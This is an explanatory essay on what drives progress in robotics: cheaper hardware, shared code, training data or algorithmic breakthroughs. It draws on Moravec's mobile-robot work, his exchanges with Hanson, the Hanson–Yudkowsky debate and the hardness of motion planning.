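# What drives progress in robotics: hardware, shared code or algorithmic breakthroughs

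## Two views of what moves robotics forward

The best-established robots repeat the same movements all day in car factories. Others now vacuum floors, help defuse bombs and drive taxis, and companies in China and the United States are building humanoid robots for general work. Over the decades, robots have become much better at some things and hardly better at others, and people in the field disagree about why.

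One view is that robotics advances mainly through better hardware and code sharing. A robot's hardware (its processors, sensors, motors, gears, batteries and body) gets cheaper and better from year to year, and engineers increasingly reuse software that other teams wrote, usually as open source. If these two trends drive most progress, robots should improve at a fairly even pace, and price trends should show roughly when a given ability will become affordable. The other view is that a robot stays incapable of a task until someone finds an algorithmic breakthrough, a new method that does something existing methods could not do with the same hardware and data, or could do only at far greater expense. Nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will happen.

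Both camps can cite recent news. The average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400, according to the Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds in Beijing in 2026, while the fastest entrant a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the same publication that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult for a robot.

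### How a robot works

Most robots repeat four steps many times a second: sensing, state estimation, planning and control. Cameras, laser range finders (which use light to measure distance) and gauges on the joints supply raw numbers. The software uses these numbers to estimate the robot's state, meaning its location, the positions of its joints and what lies around it. Wheels slip and cameras sometimes face into the sun, so the software has to combine several unreliable readings into a best guess. Planning then picks a course of action, such as a path for moving an arm from the table to the shelf without hitting the lamp. Control turns the plan into commands for the motors and corrects them when the arm drifts off the path.

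In *A Robot in Every Home*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates (2007) described how a slow control loop can send a robot down a staircase. A simple program reads all the sensors, processes the readings, commands the wheels and starts again. If a sensor detects the edge of a staircase while the program is still processing old readings, the robot drives over the edge. A faster processor would shorten the loop and might prevent the fall. A better program on the same processor might also prevent it by handling each sensor separately, so that a new reading takes effect at once. Gates's engineers chose the better program, but the problem itself does not determine which remedy will come first.

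In many newer robots, a trained program called a policy replaces some of the hand-written steps. The policy turns what the robot senses into what it does. It is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and it can take over several steps of the chain at once. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error against a numerical reward, such as the distance walked without a fall. A physical robot would wear out long before completing enough trials, so engineers mostly run them in a simulator. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations, which often come from a person steering the robot. It needs no reward, but somebody has to produce every demonstration, usually in real time.

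Writing a planner by hand mainly takes thought and programming time, whereas training a policy also takes computing power and recorded experience.

### Cheaper parts and shared code

Gates compared the robotics industry of 2007 with the computer industry of the mid-1970s. He likened factory robots to mainframes and hobbyists with Lego kits to home computer clubs. He based his case for growth partly on falling prices. A megahertz of processing power cost more than $7,000 in 1970 but only pennies by 2007. The price of a laser range finder had dropped from about $10,000 to about $2,000 in a few years. Satellite positioning chips, video cameras and good microphones had also become affordable. He wrote that such parts allowed commercial robots to vacuum a room or help defuse a roadside bomb, which they could not have done a few years earlier.

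The rest of Gates's case was about software. Robotics had no standard operating software, little of the code for one machine worked on another, and builders usually had to "start from square one". Gates credited Microsoft's BASIC, a simple programming language of the 1970s, with solving the same problem for personal computers. It let programs written for one machine run on another, and it drew more people into the industry by making programming easier. Microsoft Robotics Studio was meant to do the same for robots. It offered a library for handling many sensors at once and a simulator for testing designs. It also ran each sensor or motor program as a separate process, so a failed program could be restarted without rebooting the whole robot. Gates was describing his own company's product, and his diagnosis fit it, but others shared that diagnosis. Robotics did get widely shared software in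 the following years, though it did not come from Microsoft.

Gates's own article shows a limit to the comparison with BASIC. He conceded that telling an open door from a window could be "devilishly tricky" for a robot. Sharing code spreads a solution once somebody has it, and in 2007 nobody had a good general solution to that problem. Shared code can still save researchers from rebuilding the same basic software and increase the number of people who try, but this effect is indirect and hard to measure.

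Eight years later Gill Pratt made a broader version of the case. Pratt had designed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that the Pentagon's research agency announced in 2012. Pratt (2015), in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?*, listed eight technical drivers:

- faster computers
- better tools for design and computer-controlled manufacturing
- better energy storage
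- more efficient power electronics
- faster and more widely available local wireless links
- a larger and faster internet
- growing worldwide data storage
- growing worldwide computing power

Industries much larger than robotics pay for nearly all of these, and roboticists benefit. The same is true of more recent parts. The Hindustan Times traces improvements in robots' electric motors to consumer drones and improvements in their batteries to electric cars. This is a strength of the steady view, since such parts would have improved even without clever work by roboticists.

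Pratt added two newer technologies, deep learning and cloud robotics, on top of the eight drivers. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on very large sets of examples. Cloud robotics lets every robot learn from the experience of all the others over a network. Pratt estimated that people exchange information at about 10 bits per second and machines at more than a billion, roughly 100 million times faster. A year later, researchers at Google gave the practical reason for sharing experience in *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (2016), warning that a robot which learns only from its own experience could take far too long to become useful. Pratt's scheme also included ordinary code sharing, and TIME's *The Cloud Will Be the Key to Our Robotic Future* (2015) counted open-source software among the things that would improve robots.

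Pratt belongs only partly to the steady camp. He expected these technologies to reinforce one another, and the title compares the result to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago. Although the inputs grow steadily, he had a sudden outcome in mind, but he gave no date for it. It also depended on robots first having a way of representing knowledge that carries over from one situation to another. That was an open research problem, and falling prices would not necessarily solve it.

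### The case for new ideas

Some evidence for the other camp comes from the same years. Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon University's entry in a desert race for driverless vehicles, thought the hardware was mostly ready and the remaining issue was "getting the software right". Gates quoted the remark in support of a common software platform, but it equally supports the view that the cost of parts was no longer the obstacle.

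In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at a company event, and Understanding AI concludes that people were apparently controlling them remotely. The robots' hardware was capable of the job, but their software could not do it without help. Remote control works as a rough experiment because it keeps the robot's body and replaces its software with a human operator. If the robot then succeeds at the task, its body was not the obstacle.

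The experiment does not show whether the missing program requires one new idea, many small repairs or more training. It also does not show what is needed for tasks at which the operator fails too. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch, but the roboticist Ludovic Righetti told the Hindustan Times that robot hands cannot match that sensitivity. Work that depends on fine touch needs better sensors as well as better programs.

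Some people in the industry expect the missing software to arrive in one leap. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, and a year later that it was nearly here for physical AI (The Irish Times, *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*, 2026). Huang's company sells the processors that such a moment would require, so his forecast deserves some skepticism. It also shows that a person can believe in both steady hardware progress and a sudden result.

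### Large insights and small ones

The disagreement also arises outside robotics. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about how quickly an AI might improve itself, and whether a single project could leave all the others behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Much of the argument was about whether progress consists of large ideas or small ones.

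Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team invented the computer mouse and in 1968 demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who build them. But his team did not become spectacularly productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

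Hanson later generalized this by distinguishing a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning its many small modular ones. He argued that if AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers follow common standards and share their content, the whole field advances together. He also calculated that if progress came from deep insights instead, twenty that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even that was far too little for one project to overtake the world, and he saw no sign of such a series of insights. In AI research he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts", tried in systems that had far too little content.

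Yudkowsky took the other side, arguing that "architecture is mostly about deep insights." One of his examples was the Bayes net, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached. He also appealed to the history of science. Alchemists memorised many recipes but never made the philosopher's stone, and the work became much easier once chemists understood what matter is made of. He dismissed the plan to match the brain's computing power and run the best available neural network on it, which he likened to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". The roboticist Hans Moravec had defended a similar plan, in which computing power determined how fast robots improved.

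They also disagreed about sharing. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could share what they had learned, because each had its own architecture and so, in effect, its own language. Hanson replied that new technologies always start with many different designs and then settle on standards. Later practice favours Hanson on this point. Many robotics teams now start from a neural network that somebody else has trained on images and text, which is shared content in Hanson's sense. But this sharing works because so many teams adopted similar architectures, and the two men disagreed about where such architectures come from.

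Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was writing about robots, and neither had measurements. Hanson said the answer would depend on how often powerful insights occur and how many of them the goal requires. Yudkowsky replied that the first question is whether compact insights exist at all, and the second is how soon people are likely to find them. Robotics has a long enough record to provide some evidence on both points.

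### Speed and source are separate questions

Whether progress comes from hardware or ideas is a separate question from whether it is steady or sudden. Steady hardware improvement, for example, can produce a sudden gain in what a robot can do. Suppose a walking robot has a quarter of a second to choose its next foothold, and the best program takes 64 seconds on its onboard computer. The program must run 256 times faster, which requires eight doublings of computer speed. If speed doubles every two years, the program will still take half a second after fourteen years, and the robot will not be able to walk until year sixteen.

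The robot could also walk this week without a faster computer. One programmer might find a method 256 times faster, or twenty programmers might each speed up the old method by 32%, which multiplies to about the same factor. An outside observer would see a robot that couldn't walk start walking, whether the cause was steady hardware improvement, a breakthrough or an accumulation of small ideas. Algorithmic progress includes all gains from better methods, whatever their size, so it covers both the breakthrough and the small ideas.

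Deep learning, as Pratt described it in 2015, combines these cases. The algorithms had existed for some time, but large collections of training examples and cloud computing power had made them work, and the speed of the improvement surprised even experts. The advance came years after the algorithms were invented, and it depended on them as well as on the data and computing power.

Processors can also become available before there are algorithms that can put them to use, which researchers call a hardware overhang. A new method can then bring a sudden, large improvement, whose size depends on how much unused hardware has built up. Years of chip-making supply much of that gain, even though the new method gets most of the attention.

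### Data as a third input

Large datasets don't fit either camp's account very well. Language models learned from internet text, but robots have no comparable record of physical contact with the world (Fortune, 2026). Companies can buy processors more cheaply each year, but not this data, because someone has to record it. In 2024 AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through chores in rooms that include a mock convenience store, according to the Hindustan Times.

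A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American said that each step towards generalization, such as a different table, different lighting or another sock, seems to take about ten times more data. At that rate, if the first task takes three days of data collection, the next step takes a month and the one after that most of a year. Deepak Pathak of the robot-software company Skild hopes for a "data flywheel", according to Fortune, in which robots at work generate the data that makes the next robots better. This is hard to start because customers have little reason to buy robots that do not yet work well. In the meantime, remote operators can help the robots with the hard parts, but their wages add to the cost.

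The Robot Report describes a heated debate between roboticists who want to collect more data and those who trust "good old-fashioned engineering". *China's robot firms' lament* (Chen, 2026) found that Chinese firms lacked both data and a good "brain" to make use of it. A method that needs only a tenth of the data has the same effect as having ten times the data, so better methods and more data can substitute for each other, much as a faster program substituted for a faster computer in the walking example.

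### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to establish which input did the work in a particular episode.

1. What could robots do before, and what could they do afterwards? Demonstration videos are poor evidence for this. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts. Commercial use is a different measure again, and a slow one: the roboticist in Scientific American, who recalls that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, could not personally buy a ride until 2024. Nor does a retreat from the market prove that the machines failed. The American grocer Kroger announced in late 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses, and The Irish Times explains that such warehouses need a high and predictable volume of orders to make money.

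2. Which inputs changed in between? The candidates are hardware, shared code, methods and data, and usually several of them moved. An input that stayed the same throughout can have been necessary, but it cannot explain why the change came when it did.

3. Could anyone have foreseen it? Most advances look inevitable ten years later, so the useful evidence is what people wrote beforehand, preferably with a date or a stated condition. A price trend that somebody extended correctly counts for the steady view. Surprise among the specialists counts against it, though only weakly, because the threshold in the walking example would surprise anyone who had not worked out where it lay.

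4. What would have happened had one input stayed fixed while the others changed? This is the counterfactual test, and it is the hardest of the four, because two inputs can each be indispensable. If the walking robot gets a computer 16 times faster and a program 16 times faster, it walks, and it would have failed with either one alone. No division of the credit follows from that, except that each supplied four of the eight doublings. Nobody can rerun history with the old chips, but engineers can sometimes run an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one, and then compare the results.

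## Computing power and mobile robots: Hans Moravec's argument

Mobile robots come close to offering that comparison. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, worked for about thirty years on getting robots through cluttered rooms and corridors without hitting anything or getting lost. In that time the computers became about a thousand times faster, and his group replaced its methods more than once. He also made the strongest historical case that computing power mattered most.

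Moravec first made this argument as a student, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He estimated that human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as edge detection, to a million-point image every second. The laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought this gap distorted the whole field, because researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed little computation, with no evidence that any existed. He compared them to people designing aircraft without a strong engine. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and good wings could come after some experience with bad aeroplanes.

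John McCarthy, who led the Stanford laboratory, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would lead to human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, though he conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase. He also proposed a test. If a brute-force solution to vision existed and lacked only speed, Moravec could demonstrate it slowly on the laboratory's newer machine, which by Moravec's figures could fully process one image in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. The test was fair because running a working program on a slow computer delays its answer but doesn't make it wrong.

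The essay still persuades researchers. New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer-vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing specialised network structures. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing power outperformed them, and the researcher traced the lesson back to Moravec.

### From the Stanford Cart to grid maps

Moravec's first research robot was the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform with a television camera. Engineers had built it in the early 1960s to study remote control of a lunar rover. His thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), describes many troubles besides slow computing. One radio link sent the Cart in the wrong direction a third of the time. The video transmitter took another student 18 months to build, and Moravec spent nine more months repairing and replacing it after he drove the Cart off a ramp.

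Moravec's first obstacle-avoiding program tracked features in the image as the Cart rolled forward and used their apparent motion to calculate their distance. It reached a wrong answer 10 to 20% of the time. He then noticed that his pet lizards swayed their heads before pouncing on a fly. He mounted the camera on a motorised slider, which made the obstacle avoider possible by letting the Cart take nine pictures from precisely known positions at each stop. The nine pictures formed 36 pairs, each giving a separate estimate of a feature's distance, so one bad match rarely spoiled the result.

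The Cart was still very slow, moving one metre every ten to fifteen minutes and taking about five hours to finish a 20-metre course, as Moravec reported in *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (1981). Carnegie Mellon University's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)* adds that the Cart lost its way about every 20 metres. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, is such a rough measure of computer speed that Cyberneticzoo's *Stanford Cart* rates the same computer at 2.5 MIPS instead of 1.

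The next method used a cheap sonar rangefinder that Polaroid had developed for focusing cameras. Its beam was 30 degrees wide, which made it hard to use for mapping (Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984*). An echo from three metres away means only that something lies along an arc about 1.6 metres long. Moravec's laboratory therefore stopped trying to locate each object. Instead, it divided the floor into a grid of square cells and collected evidence about whether each was empty or occupied.

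*High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar* (Moravec and Elfes, 1984) describes the rules for updating the map. Each reading is evidence that the cells inside the beam are empty up to the distance of the echo. If a cell has emptiness score E and a new reading contributes e, the new score is E + e − E × e. Two readings of 0.5 give 0.75, and a third raises the score to 0.875. Each reading is also evidence that some cell on the arc at the distance of the echo is occupied. The program multiplies each arc cell's share of that evidence by 1 − E, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one.

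Suppose the arc crosses four cells, each with a share of 0.25, and other readings have given three of them an emptiness score of 0.9. Those three shares each shrink to 0.025, and after rescaling the fourth cell holds 77% of the evidence. A few hundred vague readings combined this way can locate objects to within a foot, with less than a second of computing.

The computer still ran at about 1 MIPS, yet a robot called Neptune crossed a cluttered nine-metre laboratory using less than a minute of computer time. Per metre, that was roughly a hundredth of what the Cart needed. Part of the improvement came from the sonar ring, which measured distances that the Cart had to calculate from pictures. But vision had also become faster at 1 MIPS, taking 30 to 60 seconds per metre.

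The program that recognised a place by matching two maps offers a cleaner comparison. The first version tried every shift and rotation and multiplied every pair of cells. For a map 50 cells wide, this took about 50⁵, or 300 million, multiplications and a good fraction of an hour. Comparing only the occupied cells cut the time to a few minutes. Matching coarse versions of the maps first and then refining the result cut it to under a second. Together, these changes made the program roughly a thousand times faster on the same computer. If computer speed doubles every two years, hardware alone would take twenty years to produce the same gain.

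Better methods also made the robots more reliable. The laboratory's feature-tracking programs became faster and more accurate over several versions, but robots using them still went astray after about 100 metres, according to Moravec's *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (1996). Chance clusters of errors passed the programs' consistency checks. The first grid program avoided this problem because one bad reading changed a few cells only slightly. Moravec's *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots* (1988) describes grid-guided robots that ran for hours with people milling around them. By 1990, grid programs on 20-MIPS workstations navigated in real time and failed about every 1,000 metres, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)*.

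Three-dimensional grids would show table tops and other overhangs that a flat map misses, but Moravec expected them to need a thousand times as much computing. In 1992 he went to a supercomputer company, Thinking Machines, to try them on its hardware. After seven months of programming he had a version that ran on an ordinary workstation, about a hundred times faster than expected. Exploiting the symmetry of the sensor beams made the program about 10 times faster, and skipping cells that a reading could not change made it another 4 times faster. The remaining factor of 2.5 came from shared code, GNU's free compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Computer power for a given price was doubling every year by then, so hardware improvements alone would have taken between six and seven years to produce the same hundredfold gain.

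| Program | Computer speed | Pace | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart tracking visual features, 1979 | 1 MIPS | 10–15 minutes per metre | Lost about every 20 metres |
| Neptune with sonar grid, 1984 | 1 MIPS | Under a minute of computing for 9 metres | No distance reported |
| Flat grids with trained sensor models, 1990 | 20 MIPS | Real time | Failure about every 1,000 metres |
| 3D grids from camera pairs, 1996 | 100 MIPS | Under 5 seconds per pair of images | Mapping only |
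| Improved 3D grids, 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | Over one pair per second | Mapping only |

Hardware also influenced which methods the laboratory considered. Moravec admitted in 1988 that it had adopted grids reluctantly, perhaps because of habits formed when computer memories were too small to hold arrays of thousands or millions of cells.

### The ladder and the thirty-year stall

Moravec set out the mature version of his case in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). AI programs, he wrote, tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Thirty years of computer vision supplied a ladder of examples:

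- 1 MIPS: following a white line or a white spot
- 10 MIPS: following complex grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did
- 100 MIPS: following moderately unpredictable features such as roads
- 1,000 MIPS: a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings
- 10,000 MIPS: finding three-dimensional objects in clutter

The top rung of Moravec's ladder, 10,000 MIPS, is based on programs that took about an hour to find objects on a 10-MIPS computer and would take about 3.6 seconds at the higher speed. These programs pass McCarthy's test because they already worked and lacked only speed. Moravec extended the ladder to the human brain by comparing the retina with vision programs. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS and made a set of forecasts with specific dates.

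The ladder alone is weak evidence, because almost any two things that grow over time will correlate. Moravec's history of AI funding is better evidence. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because researchers were buying ever cheaper machines. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) traces the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Once prices could hardly fall further, power rose, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Soon robots were driving across countries and mapping offices. Moravec thought that robots had stalled for thirty years and then improved quickly, as they should have if computing power sets the pace.

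Moravec's *Robots, After All* (2003) argues that cost kept robots from using bigger computers. A robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, at perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. Weight was not an obstacle, because early mobile robots ran on computers outside their bodies, as Brooks noted in *Intelligence without Reason* (1991).

Faster computers also changed the kind of program people wrote. Around 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-made descriptions of letter shapes. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Better hardware had made the better method practical, so on this account many algorithmic advances are partly hardware advances. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec went further, writing that his path to intelligent robots "demands no great theories or insights", though these can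 help. He argued that evolution had produced brains in small steps and that engineers could do the same. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he granted that missing concepts might plausibly have held back reasoning programs, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing", given the megabytes of data that eyes and ears take in every second.

A German van does not fit Moravec's ladder well. Dickmanns and Graefe (1988) reported that their five-ton vehicle had steered itself by camera for more than 20 kilometres at up to 96 km/h, its top speed. Most of the processors that picked out features in the images were Intel 8086 chips (Dickmanns, 2015), which each ran at less than 1 MIPS. A dozen of them would have supplied less than 12 MIPS in total, far below the 100 MIPS that Moravec gave for roads.

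The method made up the difference. A model of the van's motion predicted what the camera should see next, and the program used the prediction errors to correct its estimates, so it needed only the latest image. Dickmanns claims on his website, Dyna-Vision, that rivals with other methods were at least ten times slower. Moravec could reply that he had put early self-driving vans on the 10-MIPS rung, and that an empty motorway is an easy road. But then the rung a vehicle reaches depends on the difficulty of the road as well as on the computer. The group also used faster hardware later. By 1997 its vehicles drove in public traffic at over 130 km/h, after two decades in which computing power had grown ten-thousandfold, according to Dickmanns's *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*.

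### Robin Hanson's questions

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson asked Moravec whose computer sets the pace of progress. If it is the median researcher's, funders could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it is the most powerful machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that the power of that machine had also stalled between 1960 and 1990, and Hanson believed some researchers had used much faster ones.

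Moravec answered that such machines were rare and disappointing. He had tried to run his grid program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but slow communication between them held it to about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation already delivered 20. He calculated that pooling all the equipment at 1% of AI sites would multiply each of those sites' power by 100, a lead of about seven years, but he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the plan would still make sense by Moravec's own logic, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got enormous computing power overnight, but he maintained that "under current circumstances" computing power set the pace.

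Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec's examples could not show that faster computers would help in the fields these researchers had chosen.

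Moravec replied that the pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He said real intelligence needed trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether that knowledge would be acquired as fast as hardware improved. Moravec never answered directly, but he said bigger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet done, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. On this account, data is a separate input from computing power.

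### Fewer researchers, bigger computers

Moravec then offered a simple model in which a researcher and a fully supported workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The hardware must therefore improve a millionfold, which takes log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9, yearly doublings. If each researcher starts with m times the baseline computing power, the wait is log₂(1,000,000/m) years.

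With 1,000 researchers, the programme costs $200 million a year, half for salaries and half for computers. Moravec kept the $100 million for computers fixed and divided it among fewer people. With 1,000 researchers, the hardware is ready in year 20. With 500, each researcher gets twice the computing power and the hardware is ready in year 19. With 125, each gets eight times the power and it is ready in year 17, and with 10, each gets a hundred times the power and it is ready in year 14. The years are rounded up.

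Moravec's calculation leaves out the fired researchers' salaries. If funders also spend that money on computers, each of the N remaining researchers gets 2,000/N − 1 times the baseline.

| Researchers | Power per researcher, Moravec's version | Years to wait | Power with freed salaries added | Years to wait | Researcher-years by Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | 19.9 | 1× | 19.9 | 20,000 |
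| 500 | 2× | 18.9 | 3× | 18.3 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8× | 16.9 | 15× | 16.0 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100× | 13.3 | 199× | 12.3 | 140 |

The extra money can at most double the computer budget, and a doubling of computing power takes one year, so it brings the date forward by at most a year. Firing 99% of the field's researchers and spending everything on computers would bring it forward by less than eight of the twenty years.

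The last column reflects a condition that Moravec attached to each cut and that the hardware dates leave out. The remaining researchers had to make all the discoveries the original 1,000 would have made. Ten people would have 140 researcher-years for work that would have taken 20,000, so each would have to discover about 143 times as much per year. Moravec did not believe they could. He wrote that progress in computing had come from hundreds of thousands of people making frequent small contributions and occasional large ones, and that many of these depended on luck, which in turn "depends on having enough lottery tickets."

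Suppose each researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of finding a necessary idea. A field of 1,000 researchers has a 63% chance of finding it within a year. Ten researchers have a 1% chance per year and a 13% chance over fourteen years. Faster computers might improve those odds by letting each researcher try more things, but the model contains no estimate of how much.

Hanson asked for that estimate. He wanted a production function, a formula giving the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power, along with the number of trials required. He also noted that if extra workers never get in one another's way, the model implies that funders should stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware becomes cheap enough. A million researchers could put in 20,000 researcher-years in about a week. The plan is absurd because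 discoveries build on earlier ones and people need time to learn from failed attempts. If Moravec accepts this, hardware determines only the earliest possible date, and the search for methods can cause further delay.

### What the correlation can show

Each rung of the ladder shows that a certain speed was enough for the best program of its day, but not that a better program would have needed as much. The map-matching program became a thousand times faster while still running at 1 MIPS, during the decades when Moravec said AI had stalled. His account of the stall is accurate about computer budgets, but it leaves out what robots gained in the move from the Cart to the grid.

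The recovery after 1990 also had more than one cause. Moravec wrote in 2003 that a scanning laser from the German company Sick, priced at about $5,000, had greatly improved two-dimensional maps in the early 2000s. The laser supports the broader view that hardware drives steady progress, but it does not show that processors determined the rate. Programs had also begun to learn how to interpret sensor data, which helped robots cope with smooth walls that reflect sonar like mirrors.

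On a 1,000-MIPS machine, the Cart's program would do ten minutes of computing in 0.6 seconds. The robot would move briskly but still lose its way about every 20 metres. On a 1-MIPS machine, the 3D grid program of 1996 would need up to 500 seconds for each pair of images, not much less than the Cart's pause at every metre, but would produce a far richer map. However, the program used nearly 16 megabytes of memory, and the Cart's computer had half a megabyte, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Progress in Robot Spatial Awareness*. The better map therefore came from the method, but it took better hardware to store the map and compute it fast enough to be useful.

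This exchange still understates hardware's contribution, because it takes the 1996 program as given. Moravec had argued in 1976 that more processing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment instead of working everything out in advance. A single 20-metre trial with the Cart took five hours. Researchers who can run the same trial in minutes find their mistakes sooner, and they may have needed faster computers to discover some of the methods that later looked like substitutes for computing power.

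## Motion planning: hardness proofs, random sampling and faster processors

Moravec's robots rolled across floors, so their programs only had to choose a route on a flat map. An arm is harder to steer, because turning one joint moves everything beyond it, and no part of the arm may hit nearby objects or the arm itself. Motion planning is the search for a movement that avoids such collisions. It is the clearest case of theoretical computer science applied to robotics. About a decade before anyone had a practical planner for robots with many joints, theorists proved that the general problem was extremely hard.

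### Treating an arm as a point

*Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Orthey, Chamzas and Kavraki, 2023) dates the start of the field to around 1979, when Tomas Lozano-Perez introduced configuration space as a general way to plan movements for any jointed machine. A configuration is a complete list of the robot's joint positions. An arm with two joints has two angles, so each configuration can be drawn as a point on a square sheet of paper. Shaded areas mark the pairs of angles at which the arm hits something, and planning a movement means drawing a line from one point to another that avoids them. An arm with seven joints needs a seven-dimensional space, but the problem has the same form.

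*Fast obstacle evaluation of the configuration space for a construction towercrane* credits Udupa with the idea of shrinking the robot to a point, and says that Lozano-Perez later borrowed the term "configuration space" from mechanics and popularised it. Lozano-Perez (1983), in *Spatial Planning*, gave algorithms for computing the forbidden regions. That computation is the difficult part, because a lamp with a simple shape becomes a complicated curved region in seven dimensions.

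### Reif's proof and the exact methods

Also in 1979, the computer scientist John Reif proved that the general motion planning problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in that class. Computer scientists generally believe no such method exists and the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially.

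*Lower bounds for motion planning* (LaValle, 2020) describes the construction behind the proof. Reif designed a robot with many dangling parts and a complicated system of tunnels that together simulate a simple computer, so moving the robot through the tunnels amounts to running a program. A planner that could always quickly determine whether the robot gets through could also quickly determine how the program ends. John Canny later proved that motion planning is no harder than the hardest problems in PSPACE. Other researchers found that even sliding rectangular boxes around a rectangular warehouse is PSPACE-hard.

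The proof shows that the problem is hard when the number of moving parts can grow without limit, but a typical arm has six or seven joints. LaValle points out that if the number of dimensions has any fixed cap, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the problem is formally easy, because known methods then take time that grows only as a power of the number and complexity of the obstacles. This has no practical value, since the cap turns the exponential running time into an enormous constant.

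Those known methods are exact, meaning they find a path whenever one exists and otherwise report that there is none. One method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, cuts configuration space into cells and takes time that is doubly exponential in the number of dimensions. Canny's method is singly exponential because it builds a network of paths without first building the cells, as *Canny's Roadmap Algorithm* explains. With a base of 2 and seven dimensions, singly exponential means 2⁷, or 128, while doubly exponential means 2¹²⁸, a number with 39 digits. Despite this large improvement, Canny's method did not produce a usable planner. The textbook chapter *Motion Planning in Higher Dimensions* describes exact methods for spaces of any dimension as "more of an intellectual curiosity" because nobody has put them into practice.

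### Why a grid fails

A programmer might instead divide each joint's range into 100 steps and check every combination for collisions. Two joints give 10,000 combinations, three give a million, and seven give 10¹⁴. At a million checks per second, two joints would take a hundredth of a second and three would take one second, but seven would take more than three years. Storing the results at one bit per combination would take 12.5 terabytes for seven joints.

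Even this grid would be coarse. If a joint can turn full circle, each step is 3.6 degrees, which moves the tip of a one-metre arm by about six centimetres. A good search program can skip many of the combinations, but in the worst case it must still examine an exponential number of them. Each additional joint multiplies the number of grid points by 100. Processor speed would have to double almost seven times to make up for that, which would take about 13 years at one doubling every two years.

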